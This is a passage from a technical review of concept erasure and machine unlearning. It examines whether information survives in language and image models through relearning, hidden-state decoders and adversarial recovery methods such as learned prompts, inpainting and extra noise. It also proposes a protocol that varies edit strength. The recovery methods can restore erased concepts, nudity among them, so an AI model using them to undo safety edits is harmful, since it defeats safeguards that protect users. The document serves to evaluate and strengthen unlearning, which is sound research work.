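Relearning with other data comes closer to Deeb and Roger's design. Xu, Yue and colleagues report that 10% of the forgotten data was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. Most of the recovered text then came from outside the relearning set, though they didn't select the texts to be independent. They also tried data that the model was allowed to keep, and unrelated data, after using a method called WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights:

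| Relearning data | Text to forget: after unlearning → after relearning | Text to keep: after unlearning → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Text to keep | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
| Unrelated text | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

They call this unlearning "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier matters because a tester who had used only unrelated text could have concluded that the information was gone, even though other data might have brought it back. In their more heavily damaged but recoverable models, relearning restored performance, but adversarial prompts, worked examples and lower numerical precision did not. Removal also had side effects, since accuracy on the text to keep was still 7 to 12 points below the original after relearning.

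### Does distance from the original model predict recovery?

The mean PCA distance in the first table is meant to predict whether relearning will work. For each layer, Xu, Yue and colleagues find the two directions along which the original model's representations vary most. They measure how far the average representation has moved in the plane these directions define, then average over layers. The models that recovered had distances of about 10 after unlearning, and the one that didn't had a distance of 133.

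This distance is useful for spotting a model that unlearning has wrecked, but it doesn't measure how much information about a concept remains. Adding the same vector to every representation can produce any distance without removing anything, and an edit that deletes grammatical number along a third direction can produce a distance of zero. The measure also requires the original model for comparison, so it describes only how much the network has changed.

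### Answers in the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues studied how an unlearned model might keep an answer in its inner layers without producing it. A language model predicts the next token from its last hidden state, R. It multiplies R by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

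There can be a direction v in which R can move without affecting the output. If moving along v raises all the scores equally, the model behaves the same wherever R lies along v, even if that position identifies the answer exactly. The direction v is called ε-insensitive if moving R one unit along it changes every score by an amount within ε of a common value.

Their theorem turns this into two bounds. Let S be the sensitive answer, Z the predicted token and C the text that the model has read so far. Let μ_S be the average position along v for a given answer, and let τ be the standard deviation of random noise around it. Then

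I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, which equals its variance if μ_S is normally distributed. Suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 1, τ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01. The hidden state then holds at least 1.16 bits about the answer, while the output reveals at most 0.00014 bits beyond what the text already reveals. Making ε smaller lowers the second bound without changing the first.

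The theorem's assumptions don't fit ordinary language models very well. It assumes that the noise is independent of both the answer and the text, but when a network runs without randomness, the text determines R, so there is no such noise. The first bound is also uninformative for a concept with a finite number of values, such as singular and plural, because μ_S then has zero entropy power and the bound reduces to I(S; R) ≥ 0.

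The softmax argument proves, without either assumption, that a model *can* keep an answer in its last hidden state without revealing it in the output. To find out whether unlearning methods produce such models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder at each layer to generate the forgotten answers from the hidden states. They trained each decoder on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%.

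On all three benchmarks, the decoders generally recovered more from some inner layers than appeared in the model's output. For example, when asked what year a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while a decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

These decoders are fresh probes, and the test questions are new to them, but the answers may not be. On the TOFU benchmark, the material to forget was 400 questions about 20 invented authors. Unless all the questions about an author go in either the training set or the test set, a decoder trains on roughly 16 answers about each author and can use them to guess the other four. An author's name might reveal a nationality, or one book's title might suggest the genre of another. On the news benchmark, each task has only 20 test items, so differences of several points could be due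 to chance.

A never-taught control would be easy to build on TOFU, because its authors are fictional and can't have appeared in a model's pretraining data. One could fine-tune a model on all of TOFU's authors except those 20, then train the same decoders on its hidden states. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't include such a model. Without it, the gap between the decoders and the output could partly reflect what the decoders learned from the 80%.

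### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

Image generators pose the same problem, but a tester can give them part of a picture as well as words. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to stop such a model from drawing, say, a church. *Avoidance* redirects the guidance, so the word "church" produces a different image, though the model could still draw a church. *Destruction* makes the model unlikely to produce images of churches, whatever the prompt.

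The study applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. The table compares three of the methods. UCE edits the weights that connect the prompt to the image. Gradient ascent trains the model to make images of the concept less likely. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

| Share of images in which a classifier recognized the concept | UCE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
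|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the erased concept | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Learned prompt | 71.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Extra noise while generating | 21.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Filling in a masked picture | 69.1% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Finishing the original model's image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| The same, after 10 steps | 62.1% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Prompts for unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

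All three methods seem to erase the concept when tested with ordinary prompts, but a learned prompt reveals differences between them. A learned prompt replaces the words with a vector optimized to make the edited model draw the concept, without changing the model's weights. It recovered the concept in 71.2% of images after UCE but only 0.6% after gradient ascent.

The learned prompt carries some information, because the search uses example images of the concept. But the same kind of search failed after gradient ascent, so the prompt can't have been enough by itself to recover the concept. The UCE-edited model must have contributed a good deal, which fits Lu and colleagues' view that UCE works by avoidance.

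Gradient ascent's low score of 0.6% is harder to interpret because the method also damaged the model. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. If the damage had affected all concepts equally, we would expect the learned prompt to succeed in about 50% of images, so general damage doesn't explain the score. But the damage may have been worse for concepts similar to the erased one, and if a model draws badly, the classifier can fail to recognize the concept in its images even if the model still represents it.

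### When the test supplies part of the picture

An inpainting test gives the model a photograph of the concept with one region missing and has it fill in the gap. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 61.7% on this test, compared with 0.6% when tested with a learned prompt. But the classifier judged the whole photograph, including the part the model hadn't changed, so it could recognize a church from a tower that was already visible. The unedited model scored only 77.7%, and all seven erasure methods scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. Classifying the same photographs with the missing region left blank would help show how much the model added.

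Lu and colleagues also scored the filled region alone, using CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. This is a better measure, but the visible part of the image still shows the model which colours and shapes to continue. A model that had never learned what a church is could probably extend a stone wall. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues associate with avoidance, scored 23.9, lower than gradient ascent, so the scores also don't cleanly separate avoidance from destruction.

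Completion supplies information less visibly. The original model, which can still draw the concept, runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and the edited model finishes the image. Those first steps can determine much of the layout. When the original model ran 10 steps instead of 5, STEREO's score rose from 3.2% to 21.2%. The edited model was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the original model's extra steps.

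Because this test gives the model a partly completed image, its failures are more informative than its successes. After gradient ascent, the model completed only 3.2% of the images recognizably, even with 10 steps done for it. This is better evidence that the information was removed than failure with an ordinary prompt. However, the edit might have damaged the model's ability to complete images in general, which could be tested by giving it partial images of unrelated concepts.

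The extra-noise test adds noise after every step so that the model explores more of the images it could produce, without being given an optimized prompt or part of a picture. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that this can bring a concept back, but the proof assumes that the model has kept some trace of the concept, so only the experiments can show whether it has. They also ran the test several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. This selection favours success, and running the same procedure on a model that had never learned the concept would show how large the effect is.

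Learned prompts recovered erased concepts more often than the other searches did, but they missed some. Extra noise sometimes made an edited model draw a church when both a learned prompt and a second adversarial search had failed. Lu and colleagues saw such recoveries even after gradient ascent and STEREO, the two methods that had looked most destructive.

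## How do tests measure one intervention and claim another, and which design prevents it?

A recovery test can mislead by supplying the answer it looks for. Researchers can also go wrong before any recovery test, by performing one edit and drawing a conclusion about a different one. The two can differ in four ways:

| What differs | What researchers did | What they can't conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
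| Operation | Shifted or shrank a signal, or deleted one direction | The representation no longer carries the concept |
| Place | Edited one layer or one word position | The model no longer carries the concept |
| Means | Told the model to avoid the concept, or steered it while it ran | The weights or activations have lost the concept |
| Success measure | Measured accuracy, confidence or reconstruction error at the output | No reader can recover the concept |

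### Different operations under one name

Researchers use "suppress" and "ablate" for several operations on the component of a representation along a direction v:

| Operation | Component along v afterwards | Information left along v |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | v·x − c | All |
| Scaling, λ below 1 | (1 − λ)(v·x) | All, apart from rounding |
| Zeroing or projection | 0 | None |
| Replacement by the mean | The average of v·x over all inputs | None |
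| Resampling | The value from another input, chosen at random | None about this input |

Setting a component to zero removes the same information as setting it to the mean, but the two can affect the output very differently. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. Replacing both values with 4 leaves later layers with no evidence either way. Replacing both with 0 also erases the difference, but later layers receive a value far below the 3 that normally means "false".

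*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these operations on one scale, suppression strength. A strength of 0 leaves the neuron unchanged, 1 moves it to the midpoint between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and 2 swaps the two values. In the example, zeroing the neuron has a strength of 5 for the true statement and −3 for the false one. Replacing the neuron's value with the mean has a strength of about 1 on average, but the strength varies between pairs of statements, most of all when the two values are close.

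One study edited the one or two neurons that mattered most for judging statements true or false in each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. Lines fitted at strengths 0, 1 and 2 predicted the responses at 0.5 and 1.5 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond 2, the responses levelled off. Zeroing a neuron tests only one point on this curve, and the researcher doesn't choose which. The study covers a single task read from a single token, so the linear relationship may not hold elsewhere.

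The number of directions deleted matters as much as the strength of the edit. Jiang deleted a single probe direction from small networks trained on parity or on tracking the order of three shuffled objects, and performance fell by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions that repeated probing found removed 78% to 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random deletions of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. So the small effect of deleting one direction was not evidence that the networks could do without the information.

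### Different places and means

An edit and a probe can act on different representations even when both are labeled "layer 5". Jiang gives an example from Mamba, a type of language model that updates a running state as it reads. Each Mamba block returns its new contribution separately from the sum of earlier ones, so a tester who saves only the sum gets the representation from one block earlier. The saved representation differed from the correct one by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

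An erasure method can also suppress a concept without changing the model itself. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) gave 31 edited image generators a barrier score, where higher values indicate deeper removal. The average was 257.6 for fine-tuning, 145.9 for recalculating some of the weights by formula, and 4.2 for guidance that steers each image away from the concept. Guidance can keep a church out of an image, for example, while the underlying model can still generate one.

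### Shrinking the features of a sparse autoencoder

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares full masking, which zeroes the neurons most active for a concept, with four partial methods. It tests Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on five labelling tasks, such as part of speech and news topic, editing either the model's own neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

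Their own partial method, APP, replaces an activation x with

x̃ = (1 − π(x))x

Here π(x) is the estimated probability that x came from an input with the target concept. APP does not change values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average. AURA, an earlier method, shrinks each neuron by a fixed fraction that depends on how well the neuron detects the concept.

The main score is the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the other concepts. These are the results for part of speech with one of Gemma's autoencoders. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

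| Method | Accuracy lost on the target | Accuracy lost on other concepts | Difference | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 67.6 points | 67.6 points | 0 | 1.71 |
| AURA | 61.5 points | 20.9 points | 40.6 | 0.36 |
| APP | 58.1 points | 27.8 points | 30.2 | 0.34 |

Full masking ranked last in 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma's autoencoders. In this example, it disrupted the target more than either partial method did, and ranked last only because it disrupted everything else just as much. The score is a good measure of how selectively an edit disrupts the output. Fereidouni and colleagues also treat it as a measure of concept removal, but measuring removal would have required training a new probe on the edited activations.

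Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 10 for nouns and near 4 for verbs. APP multiplies the noun values by almost 0 and the verb values by almost 1, so the values end up near 0 and 4. The output layer may stop recognizing nouns, but a newly trained probe can still separate the two groups perfectly. If the verb values had been 0, as is common in a sparse autoencoder, APP would have merged the groups and removed the difference. The model's accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases.

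The location of the edits also limits the conclusion. All the edits came after the network's last block, and only at the token from which the model predicts the label, so every earlier layer and every other position kept its original information.

### Telling a model not to mention something

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied suppression by instruction in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. For 17 concepts in 136 contexts, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a task, such as describing an arctic environment, and varied the rest of the prompt.

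They also trained linear probes on sentences with and without each concept. On held-out sentences, the average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on how they combined the word representations. The probe scores below come from layer 1, which had the largest gap between a ban and no mention when they averaged over all words.

| Addition to the prompt | Responses that name the concept | Average probe score | Similarity of the response to the concept |
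|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| "Include white bear in the description" | 48.3% | 0.761 | 0.395 |
| "Do not mention white bear" | 0% | 0.792 | 0.284 |
| "Do not mention flowers" | 12.3% | not reported | 0.299 |

The probe scores show that a ban can keep a word out of the output while inner layers carry the concept. But the ban is an instruction, not an edit of the activations, and it gives the model information that the plain prompt lacks. A probe at layer 1 may just detect the words "white bear" in the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore tried bans that only describe the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over layers, Llama's probe score rose from 0.138 without a ban to 0.553 with one. The description still identifies the animal, though, so this control rules out word matching but not the prompt as the source. Comparing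 the ban with a sentence that mentions white bears without requesting or banning them would show what the ban itself adds.

The 0% figure may also be partly due to the study excluding responses that broke the ban. The study reports 375 responses under the direct ban and 408 without one. If the missing 33 were excluded for breaking the ban, the model broke it about 8% of the time, not much less than the 10% rate of naming the concept unprompted.

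The study also concludes that a banned concept still influences what the model writes, because responses were slightly more similar to the concept when it was banned than when it wasn't mentioned. However, banning flowers made responses more similar to white bears than banning white bears did. That comparison isn't quite fair either, since 12.3% of the responses under the flower ban named white bears. Comparing only responses that don't name the concept would be a better test.

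### Suppressing and ablating the colour red

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) chose where a network would store a concept before training it. Their autoencoders compress a colour into four or five numbers, rescale these to a vector of length 1, and reconstruct the colour. Training used about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 to pull red towards the first coordinate. In a second design, called "isolated", training also pushed other colours away from that coordinate.

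They then compared two edits. Suppression removes the red component while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write and read the first coordinate. The table shows the increase in mean squared error:

| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: weight ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
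| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Fraser and Wielopolski conclude that weight ablation in the isolated design eliminated red completely, because the error was close to the ⅓ expected from a random colour. But a decoder that turned every pure red into black would also have an error of exactly ⅓. The error therefore shows only that red no longer comes out as red, and the compressed vector may still distinguish red from other colours.

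The two edits differ in timing as well as permanence. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the same work, explains that suppression acts after the vector is rescaled to length 1, whereas ablation acts before. If a vector of length 1 has a red component of 0.6, fully suppressing that component leaves a vector of length 0.8. In general, the new length is √(1 − α²), where α is the red component. In the isolated design, almost no colour has a negative red component, so a reader that can measure length can calculate α and restore the original vector. For that reader, a full projection (λ = 1) has removed no information.

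Weight ablation prevents vector length from revealing the removed concept at the decoder's input, because rescaling afterwards makes every vector the same length again. However, Fraser and Wielopolski point out that unusually small values before rescaling could still expose the concept.

It is unclear which suppression they applied. The main text defines it as a full projection, which would have treated cyan, opposite red on the colour wheel, much like red. The appendix version acts only on positive red components, which better fits cyan's error of 0.00. Taken literally, the appendix formula also makes the suppression strength equal to α, so a colour with a red component of 0.5 would lose only half of it.

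Whether an intervention is permanent is separate from whether it is complete. A projection that removes every trace of a concept can be switched off, while a permanent change to the weights can shrink the concept by only 1%.

### A protocol that varies the strength of the edit

The protocol below combines controls that different researchers have used separately. It is not an established standard, and it is easiest to apply to edits that act along known directions.

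An erasure claim should specify the concept, layer, position and data, and the capabilities of the method used to recover the concept. One example is "no linear classifier trained on 50,000 labelled Wikipedia sentences can predict the noun's number from layer 5 at the noun's position". The claim should also specify whether the method uses exact or rounded activations, and whether it has access to the model's weights.

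**2. Logging the edit actually applied.** Experimenters can record the representation just before the edit (x) and just after it (x′) while the network runs, then plot v·x′ against v·x. A shift gives a line of slope 1 that misses the origin. Scaling gives a slope of 1 − λ, and replacement by any constant gives a slope of 0. If the two classes fall on different lines, the edit probably depends on the label. APP would give a curve. The log should also include the number of directions, the size of the change, the numerical precision, and whether the edit comes before or after normalization.

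The log should also record how much the representations vary along v. Probe training often rescales every coordinate to the same spread, and converting the probe's direction back to the original scale can produce one along which the representations hardly vary. In one pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found that the representations varied no more along the probe's direction for parity than along a random one. Deleting that direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but we can't tell from this whether the model needed parity.

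**3. Vary λ from 0 to 1.** Useful values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, since the difference between suppression and removal appears only at the very end. For an eraser that removes several directions at once, such as LEACE, the edit becomes

x′ = x − λQ(x − μ)

where μ is the mean and Q is the matrix that picks out the part to remove. If applying Q twice has the same effect as applying it once, the edit is reversible at every λ below 1:

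x = x′ + (λ/(1 − λ))·Q(x′ − μ)

**4. Run four probes at each value.** All of them should use examples that the eraser wasn't fitted on.

- A frozen probe, trained at λ = 0, shows whether the old way of reading the concept still works.
- A fresh linear probe tests for linear removal. Its penalty on large weights should be weak enough, or the data rescaled, so that it can use a shrunken signal.
- A fresh non-linear probe looks for what a linear one can't read, such as products or lengths.
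- A fresh probe trained and tested with added noise measures whether the remaining signal is large enough to survive. The noise must stay the same size at every λ.

At each λ below 1, the test multiplies the remaining component along v by 1/(1 − λ). If the component doesn't average zero, the test multiplies its distance from the average by that factor. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the experimenter checks whether the behaviour returns.

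For example, suppose the component along v averages +1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and the network outputs "plural" when the component exceeds 0.5. It then outputs "plural" for 84% of plurals and 0.1% of singulars. At λ = 0.9, it almost never outputs "plural". Multiplying the reduced component by 10 restores both percentages, but adding 1 to it instead would make the network output "plural" for practically every noun, including the singulars. The test therefore needs inputs without the concept as well as inputs with it, as *Hidden not Deleted* also recommends.

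Multiplying by a fixed number gives the network no information about which nouns are plural, so a successful recovery must rely on information the edit left behind. Fine-tuning gives the network much more information. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) treats any accuracy regained by fine-tuning on paragraphs about a topic as a sign of suppression, although those paragraphs might help a model infer the answers.

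When the tester knows v and λ exactly, the algebra guarantees recovery apart from rounding error, so a failure means the log is wrong or rounding has destroyed the signal. The test is more informative for edits made by training, where nobody knows λ. The tester can then estimate v from a fresh probe, choose a multiplier on one set of inputs, and measure behaviour on another.

**6. Everything should be repeated with random directions.** Each random edit should remove as many directions as the real one and change the representations by about as much. If the real edit were no different from 20 random ones, it would still have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest effect.

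Edits compared across networks also need to delete the same number of directions. Jiang tested a transformer with 128 numbers per layer, trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting 32 random directions removed 4% of its accuracy above chance, and deleting 100 removed 59%. Deleting the chosen directions instead removed 83% and 93%, so the larger edit is much weaker evidence that the chosen directions matter.

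### What the protocol should find

The table gives the expected results at the tested layer, assuming the probes have enough data and have passed a positive control. "Chance" means a log loss no better than that of the best constant guess.

| | Frozen probe | Fresh linear probe | Fresh non-linear probe | Fresh probe with noise | Behaviour after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output masking by a later layer** | As before the edit | As before | As before | As before | May not return until the tester undoes the later change |
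| **Partial suppression (λ below 1)** | Anywhere from unchanged to worse than chance | As before | As before | Falls as λ approaches 1 | Returns |
| **Linear removal** | Chance if linear | Chance | Above chance if non-linear information remains | Depends on the size of what remains | Doesn't return along the erased directions |
| **Complete removal** | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance | Doesn't return |

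The whole curve is more informative than any single point. If the edited directions hold all the linear information about the concept, a fresh linear probe's accuracy stays level up to λ = 0.99 and drops to chance at λ = 1. If accuracy stays high at λ = 1, the concept is also present elsewhere in the representation, and the edit needs to include more directions. The score with noise should fall gradually in both cases, but in the second it levels off above chance if the concept's signal outside the edited directions is strong enough.

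### Results that stay ambiguous

If no noise was added and a fresh probe's accuracy still falls well before λ = 1, either rounding has destroyed the signal or the probe can't learn a large enough weight. If multiplying the edited component by 1/(1 − λ) before training the probe restores accuracy, the signal was still there and the probe had failed to learn it.

If a probe succeeds without noise and fails with it, the signal is present but weak. That may be adequate removal if the claim is about a customer who receives heavily rounded vectors, but not if it is about someone who downloads the weights.

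If all the probes fail and the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using the concept elsewhere or in another form. Repeating the protocol at other layers and positions can find copies, but finding none doesn't rule out either possibility.

Failed recovery is ambiguous too. The tester may have multiplied the wrong direction, or the later layers may have changed so much that they no longer respond to the right one. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tried to recover erased concepts in image generators by adding features found in the original model. One version of the test recovered nothing from models edited with ESD-u, which on its own would have suggested that the concepts had been removed. Another version, which chose the features differently and inserted them elsewhere, recovered bicycles, trucks, Stormtroopers, nudity and the style of Seurat.

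Finally, a fresh probe can succeed by using something correlated with the concept. Even if an edit perfectly removes the signal for gender, a probe could still predict gender from profession. Because gender can still be inferred, a claim of complete removal fails. To test whether the model has a separate signal for gender, a researcher would need to rerun the probes within each profession.
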